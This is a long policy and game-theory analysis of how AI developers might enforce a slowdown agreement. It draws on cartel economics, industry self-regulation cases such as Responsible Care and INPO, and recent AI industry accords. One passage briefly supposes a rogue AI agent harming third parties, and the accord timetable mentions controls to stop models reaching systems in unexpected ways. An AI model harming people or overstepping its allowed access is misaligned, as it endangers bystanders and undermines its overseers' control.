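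A chip embargo works slowly because the defector keeps the chips it has. If a developer normally doubles its stock every year, a complete stop in deliveries leaves it with 94% of the planned number after one month and 71% after six. Losing rented capacity reduces a developer's computing power immediately. But suppliers earn more when developers race, so they would need their own reason to refuse the defector's orders. Refusing costs them least during a shortage, when another customer will take the same chips.

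Customers may be even less willing to punish a developer for building a better model. A government could make compliance a condition of its contracts, but it would then have to go without the best model. Public exposure takes little time or money, and METR can already publish what it finds at Anthropic without the company's approval. But exposure harms a defector only if other people react against it, and news of a secret breakthrough might raise the defector's share price.

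Damages could be the most precise penalty, particularly if every developer paid a deposit in advance. An arbitrator could then divide the defector's $5.6 billion among the others, who would therefore not want to waive the penalty. The prospect of that money would also give them a reason to accuse an innocent rival, so they couldn't judge the case themselves. Deposits also tie up money, and a smaller developer may not have enough to pay one.

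Developers have already used some of these tools against each other for commercial reasons. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. Anthropic could do this alone and within days, but the cutoff could do little harm because OpenAI had its own models.

### Punishing a rival in another market

Firms that compete in several markets have more ways to punish each other. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows when this helps firms collude. Suppose two firms meet in markets A and B, and their discount factor is 0.6. A firm that keeps the agreement earns 5 per period in A and 3.5 per period in B, worth 12.5 and 8.75 after discounting. If it cheats in either market, it earns 10 there once and nothing in that market afterwards.

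| | Value of loyalty | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market A alone | 12.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Market B alone | 8.75 | 10 | No |
| Both, linked | 21.25 | 20 | Yes |

If the markets are linked, cheating in one ends cooperation in both, so a firm that cheats might as well cheat in both, for a total of 20. Cooperating in A is worth 2.5 more than cheating there, which covers the shortfall of 1.25 in B.

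Contact across markets can also make up for slow retaliation. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, describes two firms that compete on price in one market with a discount factor of δ and in another with a discount factor of δ². Rivals might, for example, take twice as long to respond in the second market. Collusion in that market alone requires a δ of at least 0.707, but if the markets are linked, 0.618 is enough to sustain it in both.

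In the earlier example, where *r* + *h* is 0.5, two developers on their own could sustain a limit on training runs if they could respond to a breach within 16.6 months. If they also competed in an equally profitable market where they could respond within 11.5 months, they could sustain the limit even if they took up to 23 months to respond to a secret training run.

Bernheim and Whinston also found that contact adds nothing when the firms are identical, the markets are identical and the cost of each unit is constant. With two copies of market B, a firm would earn 17.5 by staying loyal and 20 by cheating, so cheating would still be more profitable, as it is with one. Contact helps only if the threat of punishment in one market is stronger than it needs to be to prevent cheating there.

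Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, qualifies this result. Taxes, managers' pay and difficulty raising money can make losing a second market hurt a firm more than losing the first. Contact across markets can then help firms collude even when the markets are identical. A developer that could survive a price war in either chatbots or coding tools, but not in both, would have more to fear from a rival that could start both.

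False alarms weaken the case for linking markets. In an example from Thomas, each of two markets has a 25% chance of a temporary collapse in demand, which looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation survives in both with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16 and in neither with probability 1/16. If a collapse in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance of losing cooperation in both rises to 7/16. Developers that tied a pacing agreement to their other business would similarly risk turning one mistaken accusation into a much wider conflict.

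Evidence on airlines suggests that contact across markets affects how firms compete. *Living by the "Golden Rule"* (Evans and Kessides, 1994) studied the 1,000 largest routes between American cities and found higher fares where the airlines also met on many other routes. People in the industry explained this with a golden rule that an airline shouldn't start a price war on a rival's routes, because the rival would retaliate on the airline's own. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Ciliberto and Williams) later found that fares differed less, and changed less over time, when two airlines overlapped more. Airlines with little overlap didn't cooperate on fares. *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies* (Parker and Roller, 1997) looked for the same effect among pairs of American mobile phone companies, which are a closer match for an industry with few firms.

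Airlines are unusually well placed to punish one another because they compete on hundreds of routes, can see each other's fares, and can match a cut almost immediately. AI developers compete in far fewer markets, and they would be trying to protect a limit on the speed of development, which is much harder to observe than a fare.

### How the AI companies depend on each other

The leading developers also have a web of investments and supply contracts. The table covers ties that were public by the end of 2025.

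| Tie | Possible penalty | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Google owned part of Anthropic and supplied it with chips and cloud capacity | Withhold capacity | Google would lose revenue, and its stake would lose value |
| Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and sold it cloud capacity | Withhold capacity | Microsoft's own products used OpenAI's models |
| Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold capacity to both Anthropic and OpenAI | Withhold capacity | Long contracts worth billions of dollars |
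| Nvidia sold chips to most developers and had agreed to invest in Anthropic | Delay deliveries | Nvidia sells more chips when everyone races |
| Google and Microsoft competed in search, cloud services and office software | Cut prices in those markets | A price war would cost both of them far more than AI profits |

Google and Microsoft most resemble the airlines, because they compete in several large markets and could respond quickly in any of them. But Microsoft's main role in the frontier race is as an investor and supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that Alberto thinks dominate the frontier, mostly compete with each other in AI. They sell chatbots, coding tools and access for other businesses, and these markets may be too similar for contact across them to add much deterrence. If developers used search or office software to enforce a slowdown, the fear of retaliation that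 kept them to the speed limit could also keep prices high in those markets.

Investing in a rival reduces only the investor's temptation to race. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A also receives 20% of B's profit. If A races alone, its total income rises by 2.6 instead of 4, because it bears a fifth of B's loss. A's critical discount factor falls from 0.50 to 0.35, while B's stays at 0.50. The stake also makes A more reluctant to punish B. If A owned 15% of B and imposed a penalty that cut B's value by $40 billion, A would lose $6 billion on its shares in B.

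Supply contracts are even more one-sided. Google could seriously damage Anthropic by withholding chips, while Anthropic could only take its business elsewhere, which would matter little to Google if it was ahead in AI development. A developer that depends on a rival for chips may hesitate even to accuse it of a breach. SpaceXAI and Meta largely run their own data centres, so cloud companies have little leverage over them, and only chip makers could put serious pressure on them.

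Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by buying from several. It used Amazon's and Google's chips, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. If it rented a third of its capacity from each of the three, any one could take away only that third, and Anthropic could replace some of it elsewhere. Having several suppliers makes Anthropic freer to punish one that races, but it also makes Anthropic harder to punish for racing. All three suppliers would have to refuse together to supply Anthropic in order to shut it down, and that is the kind of joint action most likely to break the law.

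## Benefits reserved for members who keep the standard

A boycott or a price war also hurts the firms that start it, and a joint boycott may be illegal. Developers could instead reserve something valuable for firms that keep a safety standard. Olson counted such rewards among his selective incentives, which he used to explain how large lobbying groups survive. The American Medical Association lobbied for all doctors, but many paid their dues because members also got a medical journal and help with malpractice suits. Companies face the same choice. In a study of industry environmental codes, Jennifer Nash points out that a firm can enjoy much of what a trade association's lobbying achieves without joining.

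### What membership has to be worth

Suppose a safety standard costs each developer 10 a year. If membership brings benefits worth 6, a firm that intends to keep the standard would lose 4 a year by joining, so it stays out. If the benefits are worth 12, it gains 2 and joins. But without checks, a firm can collect the benefits without paying to meet the standard. A firm that plans to cheat then profits even when the benefits are worth only 6, so a badly policed group with modest benefits attracts only cheaters.

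Let *R* be the value of membership, *c* the cost of the standard, and *p* the chance that inspectors catch a cheat before it receives that year's benefits. An honest member gets *R* − *c* and a cheat expects (1 − *p*)*R*, so honesty pays when

*p* ≥ *c*/*R*.

With *R* at 12, inspectors must catch at least 83% of cheats. With *R* at 20, 50% is enough.

Late checks deter cheating less, because the cheat has already used the year's benefits and can lose only future ones. At a discount factor of 0.8, if membership brings a net gain of 2 a year, permanent expulsion costs a member 8. That is less than the 10 it saves by cheating once, so even certain expulsion wouldn't deter it. If *R* is 20, the net gain is 10 a year and expulsion costs 40, so a 25% chance of expulsion is enough. When the reward barely covers the cost of the standard, firms may therefore join intending to comply and still find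 that cheating benefits them.

A slowdown would need much larger rewards than a testing standard. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains $4 billion a year by racing while its rival paces. To remove that temptation, the benefits reserved for developers that pace would have to be worth at least $4 billion a year, or 40% of what each earns when both pace. Smaller benefits can still help if the developers also threaten to resume the race. Suppose pacing brings a benefit worth $2 billion a year, and a defector loses it at once, while everyone loses it if the agreement collapses. The critical discount factor then falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

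### Responsible Care, a standard without sanctions

The American chemical industry adopted a common standard, Responsible Care, in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its roughly 180 members to join the programme. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that the programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution levels. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

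King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as Olson would have expected, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to be members.

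Members didn't reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. This difference wasn't statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms or plants, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. The study measured toxic emissions, so it could have missed progress in other areas, such as preventing accidents.

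King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike. After an accident, a member could also point to the codes as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Companies got this protection whether or not they followed the codes. The programme was already moving towards outside verification when King and Lenox wrote, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits their research with helping to improve the programme.

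### INPO, a standard backed by insurers and a regulator

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. In many ways, INPO has as much leverage over operators as their government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to a StoneTurn report that draws on Rees's book.

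INPO sends reviewers to each plant and monitors its performance between visits. A station can compare its figures with the whole industry's, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Chief executives also have to justify their plants' results to one another. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), one nuclear executive says that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

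Peer pressure sometimes wasn't enough. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. The problems continued until March 1987, when the NRC shut the plant down after operators had slept on duty. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, the regulator Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

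Operators also have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they all contribute if damage from one plant's accident exceeds its own insurance. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but the blogger Jack Devanney says it is nearly impossible to insure a plant without it. If so, an operator that left could lose the ability to run its plant, which is worth far more than the cost of meeting INPO's standards.

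| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked members | The members themselves | Experienced plant operators |
| Peer pressure | Meetings and offers of help | Chief executives answered to one another |
| What a persistent offender risked | Expulsion, which never happened | Loss of insurance, or a report to the regulator |
| Result | Emissions fell no faster than at other firms | Rees credits it with much safer plants |

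The chemical association also held thousands of meetings and considered embarrassment its best tool, so the comparison suggests that inspections and the threat of a real loss mattered more than meetings or embarrassment. It doesn't prove this, because the industries differed in other ways. Government regulation limited competition between power companies, so one company had little to lose by helping another run its reactors better. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes INPO's separate contribution hard to measure. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have more reason than the power companies did to cut corners and less reason to share what they know.

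### What AI developers could reserve for members

| Benefit | What a firm would lose by leaving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat data | Early warnings of attacks on other developers | Keeping warnings from a non-member can endanger everyone |
| Certification | A mark that saves buyers from doing their own checks | Worthless if careless firms can get it |
| Government contracts | Public customers | Governments may want the strongest model anyway |
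| Insurance | Cover, or a lower premium | A rich developer may do without it |
| Lighter liability | Protection in court | Needs a new law, and makes accidents cheaper for members |
| Customers' trust | Buyers who can't judge safety themselves | Many buyers may care more about performance |

Some of these benefits could fund a large testing programme. If a developer faces a 5% chance each year of a $4 billion claim, its expected loss is $200 million a year. A law that halved damages for developers that met the standard would be worth $100 million a year to it, but that is only a fortieth of what it would gain by racing alone in the earlier example. The law would also have to tie the protection to passing inspections, since protection based on membership alone would recreate the smoke screen that King and Lenox described.

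Insurers had power over nuclear operators because the operators needed insurance. An AI developer can train a model without it, so governments would probably have to make insurance compulsory before insurers could enforce a standard. Developers could also share the cost of accidents, as nuclear operators do. If five developers split a $10 billion loss equally, each would pay $2 billion, so each would have a strong reason to inspect the others. But the developer that caused the accident would also pay 80% less than if it bore the loss alone, so sharing costs without inspections could make accidents more likely.

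The most valuable benefit to withhold is permission to sell, and only a government can withhold it. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for mandatory safety standards covering every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government hadn't yet decided how large the penalties would be or which models the rules would cover.

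### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The Forum also helps fund safety research and publishes reports on good practice.

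The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements are loose. According to its launch announcement, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to the Forum's work. The requirements don't include a limit on development speed or a test that models must pass.

A company that left would lose the confidential warnings and its say in joint projects. It could still read the published reports, and a large developer already sees many attacks on its own systems. The information may be worth more than the modest burden of membership, but the Forum doesn't give members enough to make them accept a demanding standard.

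### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a stronger body. Hassabis proposed the idea in July 2026, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

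Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write the rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide which outside auditors are qualified to inspect developers. The companies haven't said what enforcement powers it would have, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They also hadn't settled who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

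FINRA's standards matter to brokers because American law generally requires a firm that trades securities for the public to be a FINRA member, so expulsion puts the firm out of that business. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission also supervises FINRA. The planned AI authority would at first have neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor. A developer that left would lose its vote on the standards and perhaps a certificate, which would be valuable only if governments, insurers or large customers asked for it. If they did, the authority could become much stronger without changing its own rules.

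### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The accord isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and several others attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

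On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, as CNA (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models and stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
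| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. But like Responsible Care, it mostly specifies what a company must set up, not how safe its models must be. Outside auditors are an improvement on self-assessment, but a company could hire a lenient one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method.

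The accord also gives signatories no benefit that it denies to others. A company that withdrew would risk bad publicity and the anger of an administration that awards contracts and could impose regulation. The threat from the administration may be weak, though, because Trump has opposed slowing AI down. Companies have also been able to decline other pledges, such as an international declaration on AI safety that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in November but Google and Meta did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the declaration.

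### Whether bad publicity is enough

Reputation works as a selective incentive if customers leave unsafe developers and stay with safe ones. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models when press coverage could make this happen without a government. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs them *c* more than an unsafe one, and earn *b* each time a user adopts their product. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media cost money to follow and judge a product correctly with probability *q*, while bad media are free but right only half the time.

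If a share *s* of users follow good media, the payoffs in the model make safety profitable when

*s*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*.

With *b* at 10, *c* at 4 and reports that are right 90% of the time, developers do better by being safe only if more than half of users follow the reports. If the reports are right only 70% of the time, being safe leaves developers no better off even if every user follows them, because too many safe developers get bad reports and too many unsafe ones get good reports.

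In simulations, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that the media could produce high levels of both safety and adoption. Both collapsed when reports were unreliable, or when either the reports or the safety work cost too much.

The payoffs also limit what good coverage can achieve. Suppose a safe product is worth 4 to a user, an unsafe one is worth -6, and reports that are 90% reliable cost 0.5. Once more than about 84% of developers are safe, a user does better by adopting every product without paying for reports. Unsafe developers are then less likely to lose customers, so some can return.

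The model is theoretical, though real companies do sometimes respond to bad press. After an investigation by the news site Vox, OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it, but that was an easy change to make. The model also assumes that an unsafe product harms the person who uses it, whereas the victims of a rogue AI agent may not be customers. Users of a fast, useful AI model might keep paying for it after it had attacked somebody else.

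### Weak standards and closed doors

Critics fear that companies will make standards too easy if they write their own, and the incentives above suggest they often will. If membership is worth only 3 a year, firms won't keep a standard that costs 10, so they will either agree on one that costs less than 3 or sign a stricter one and ignore it. 李 reports a related complaint about the planned authority from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

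Other critics fear that the standards will keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. A standard that costs $50 million a year to meet would take 0.1% of sales from a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, but half the sales of one with $100 million.

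Raising the value of membership lets a standards body enforce a stricter standard, but it also does more damage to a firm the body unfairly excludes. Exempting small developers would help. Anthropic's proposed federal rules, for example, would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The standards body could also publish its tests, certify any developer that passed them, and send urgent warnings to non-members. A small developer would still be at a disadvantage if customers insisted on a certificate that the law didn't require.

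Who judges compliance matters as much as what the standard contains. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", partly because members could otherwise use penalties against their rivals. Industry funding needn't make the new body lenient, since nuclear operators also fund INPO. However, INPO can report a stubborn member to a regulator that can close its plant.

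## Leaders and laggards

Evenly matched developers can share the burden of a slowdown equally, but a leader and a laggard will disagree about what an equal share is, because the leader wants to preserve its lead and the laggard wants time to catch up. Since an agreement needs both of them, the developer that would lose less if the agreement collapsed can demand better terms. It is also more likely to break the agreement later.

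### Three terms for a slowdown

Suppose one developer is 12 months ahead of another. If they were level, each would earn 10 a year, and each month of lead moves 0.5 a year from the laggard to the leader. If both race, the laggard halves the gap within two years, because copying is easier than inventing. Racing also advances the frontier, and each developer can expect to lose 2 a year to accidents as a result. If both go at half speed, the gap closes half as fast and the expected loss falls to 1. If the leader stands still, the frontier doesn't move and there is no damage.

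The table shows what each would earn per year after those two years.

| Terms | Gap left | Leader | Laggard | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 6 months | 11 | 5 | |
| Both freeze | 12 months | 16 | 4 | The laggard |
| Both slow by half | 9 months | 13.5 | 4.5 | The laggard |
| The leader waits until they are level | None | 10 | 10 | The leader |

A freeze would keep the laggard 12 months behind, so the laggard would rather accept the accident risk and close half the gap. Slowing both developers by the same percentage would also slow the laggard's catching up, although it sounds fairer. The leader refuses to wait until they are level because it would lose a lead worth 3 a year to avoid damage of 2.

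The leader and the laggard could compromise by letting the laggard close part of the gap and then freezing. The leader would accept any remaining gap of at least 2 months, and the laggard any gap of up to 10. This range exists only because racing risks accidents. Without that risk, the leader would accept no gap below 6 months and the laggard none above 6.

Some of these compromises would be more stable than others. Suppose either developer could gain 2 by secretly speeding up for a year before the race resumed. If the agreed gap is 8 months, the leader would lose 3 a year from a return to racing, but the laggard would lose only 1. The critical discount factor is then 0.40 for the leader and 0.67 for the laggard, and the agreement fails if the laggard is less patient than that. At a gap of 6 months, each would lose 2 a year, and the critical discount factor would be 0.50 for both. A leader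 that bargains hard may therefore win terms that the laggard has little reason to keep.

### When the largest firm has the least to lose

In a price cartel, the largest firm can be the most likely to cheat. *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) studies firms that compete on price but can each serve only a limited number of customers. Suppose 100 customers will each pay up to 1 for a product that costs nothing to make, and three firms can serve 40 customers each. Under an agreement, each serves 33.3. A firm that cheats can serve 40, but in the price war that follows, its rivals can serve 80 customers, leaving it with 20. It gains 6.7 once and loses 13.3 in every later period, so the critical discount factor is one third.

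If one firm can instead serve 60 customers and the others 30 each, the large firm serves 50 under the agreement. It gains 10 by cheating. Its rivals can serve only 60 customers between them, so it still earns 40 a period afterwards, 10 less than under the agreement. The critical discount factor rises to 0.50. Compte and colleagues show that when the smaller firms can't serve the whole market between them, the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total capacity. Their formula covers agreements in which market shares stay fixed, even during a price war.

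Unequal capacity can help a cartel when capacity is plentiful. If all three firms could serve all 100 customers, the critical value would be 0.67. If two could serve 50 each and the third could serve 200, it would be 0.50. Together, the two small firms could still take every customer from the large one in a price war, but neither could take the whole market by cheating alone. While chips are scarce, AI developers are probably closer to the case in which inequality harms a cartel. In that case, the developer with the most computing power would have the least to fear from a price war.

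Inequality can even matter more than the number of firms. In 1992 Nestlé bid for its rival Perrier, which had enough capacity to supply the entire French bottled water market. Nestlé and the third large producer, BSN, could each supply about 34% of it. The merger would have left two large producers instead of three, which normally makes collusion easier. But the formula puts the critical discount factor at about 0.60 before the merger and 0.75 after it, because afterward only BSN could have retaliated. By the same reasoning, two very unequal developers might find an agreement harder to keep than three would.

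The same problem arises when firms choose how much to produce. *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005) models firms whose costs depend on how much they own of some asset. In the model, a merger that makes ownership more unequal hinders collusion. For AI developers, the asset might be chips or data.

But some inequality may help a cartel get started. *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures* (Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos, 2012) models collusion with a fixed cost of organising the cartel. In this model, moderately unequal firms collude most easily, because the leading members gain enough to cover that cost and the small ones still gain enough to stay.

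Firms may also overcome their differences by talking. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011), in *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, examined the European Commission's merger decisions and found that the Commission expected tacit collusion almost only between two firms of roughly equal size. Explicit cartels often have more members, and their sizes differ more. The merger decisions are evidence of the Commission's beliefs rather than of firms' behaviour, but the contrast suggests that unequal developers would need to negotiate terms explicitly, because they would struggle to settle on them just by watching each other.

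### When a leader waits for its rival

In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the laggard races until it catches up. Depending on the size of its lead and how far the frontier is ahead of safety, the leader slows down immediately, races a little longer before pausing, or races forever.

Take their main example again, with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. A leader that is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival earns about 35% more than the rival does. If the leader advances only as fast as safety, the rival needs 0.2 units of time to draw level. The leader's profit stays constant during the wait, because its own progress and its rival's cancel out. Per unit of current profit, the wait itself is worth

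(1 − exp(−0.6))/3 = 0.150,

and the leader discounts whatever comes afterwards by exp(−0.6), or 0.549. From a tie, joint pacing is worth 0.400 and joint racing 0.345.

| Leader | Rival | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Races forever | 0.3448 |
| Waits, then races | Races forever | 0.3396 |
| Waits, then paces | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

If the leader waits, it gains lasting safety if its rival will stop, but if the rival always races, it gains only a short period of safety and loses its lead. The leader has to choose before it knows which kind of rival it faces, because both kinds behave identically until they draw level. With these numbers, it should wait if it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will stop.

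A bigger lead makes waiting less attractive because the rival takes longer to catch up, so the leader gives up growth for longer before the benefits of joint pacing begin. Once the lead passes about 0.29, when the leader earns roughly 2.4 times as much as its rival, racing forever is worth more to the leader than starting to wait immediately, even if it is certain that the rival would pace after catching up. The rival has an incentive to race while it is behind, because slowing down too would prolong the wait and make the leader less willing to go through with it.

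A leader that is slightly ahead of safety may do best to race a little longer before it pauses. Racing preserves its lead, and the hazard is still small just above the safety line. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed and the hazard rises by 4.8 for each unit that the frontier is ahead of safety. The leader races briefly and then pauses. Its rival catches up before safety does, both wait for safety, and then they pace together. Delaying the pause is never best if the hazard is constant above the safety line, because any benefit from pausing is then greatest at the start. If the frontier is too far ahead of safety, the leader races forever, as tied firms do.

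An outsider would therefore find it hard to tell whether an agreement was working, because a laggard or leader moving at full speed might still be planning to stop or pause. Published terms could remove some of the doubt by stating how close the laggard may come to the leader before both must slow down.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) provides some support for the idea that laggards take more risks, though less than its title implies. The experiment paired 338 people, recruited online, as rival companies in the race described earlier, in which unsafe development paid more and moved a player forward faster.

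Unsafe development also increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose it half the time ended up with a 30% risk. A winner or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. The players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later, and from the second round onward its players weren't significantly more likely to choose unsafe development than players in the other groups.

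The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

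The evidence on position is fragile. The association was statistically significant in the analysis that allowed for each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048) but not in the one that didn't (*p* = 0.113). The pattern also seems to reverse for players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, since the estimates imply that they took more risks the further ahead they were. The researchers warn that these associations don't establish cause and effect.

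The experiment also had no shared disaster. A setback hurt only the player who had it, so a leader, unlike a leading AI developer, had no reason to worry about its rival's recklessness. The copying is more relevant to a restraint agreement, since it suggests that one developer's breach could spread even among developers who hadn't agreed to punish it.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also pay the laggard to stay behind. In the earlier example, a freeze would leave the leader with 16 and the laggard with 4, compared with 11 and 5 in a race. A payment between 1 and 5 a year would make both prefer the freeze. This could work as long as both stood still, because the laggard could start racing again if the payments stopped. If the leader kept developing, the laggard's threat to race would get weaker every year, and eventually the leader would have no reason to pay. If the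 leader instead made a single payment in advance, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper about rival states, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose offering technology in exchange for restraint. They base the idea on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also contributed to this restraint, and that critics worry civilian help has spread weapons technology.

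In the AI version, the leader keeps researching and the laggard stops. Suppose the leader has made 12 discoveries and the laggard has 10. When the leader makes its 13th, it gives the laggard the 11th, so the gap stays at two. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard restarts its research, both race from then on. The laggard never falls further behind, so its threat to race never weakens. Accidents also become less likely, because only one side is trying out new technology.

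The size of the gap determines whether both sides will accept. In one example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a leader that keeps it secret, and 0.45 to each side if they share it. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being decisive. A decisive discovery is worth 1 per period to the side that reaches it first and −4 to the other.

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts | Refuses, because it has a good chance of winning | Race |
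| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Sharing |
| 3 or more | Refuses, because it will probably win anyway | Accepts | Race |

If ordinary AI progress brings little benefit, a distant laggard gives up on its own, so a wide gap is enough to prevent a race. If the benefit is large enough for the laggard to keep racing however far behind it is, preventing a race requires a middle-sized gap. If the benefit is extremely large, no gap prevents a race.

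How soon a laggard gives up also depends on whether it can overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models two firms pursuing a patent that isn't valuable enough to cover both firms' research costs. If the leader can always stay ahead, even a tiny head start makes its rival quit at once. But the rival may carry on if a breakthrough could put it in front, or if it could catch up before the leader noticed. AI developers can hope for both, so a laggard may stay in the race long after it has fallen behind. Faster detection of its progress could lead it to quit, because the leader would have time to respond.

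Technology sharing would be harder for companies than the model suggests. The leader could hand over last year's model or training methods, but the laggard could then use them to compete for the same customers. The laggard would also have to give up its chance of winning, which may be what its investors paid for. Stafford and Trager point out that the laggard could still do research in related areas, as countries without nuclear weapons do with civilian reactors.

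### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have made their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

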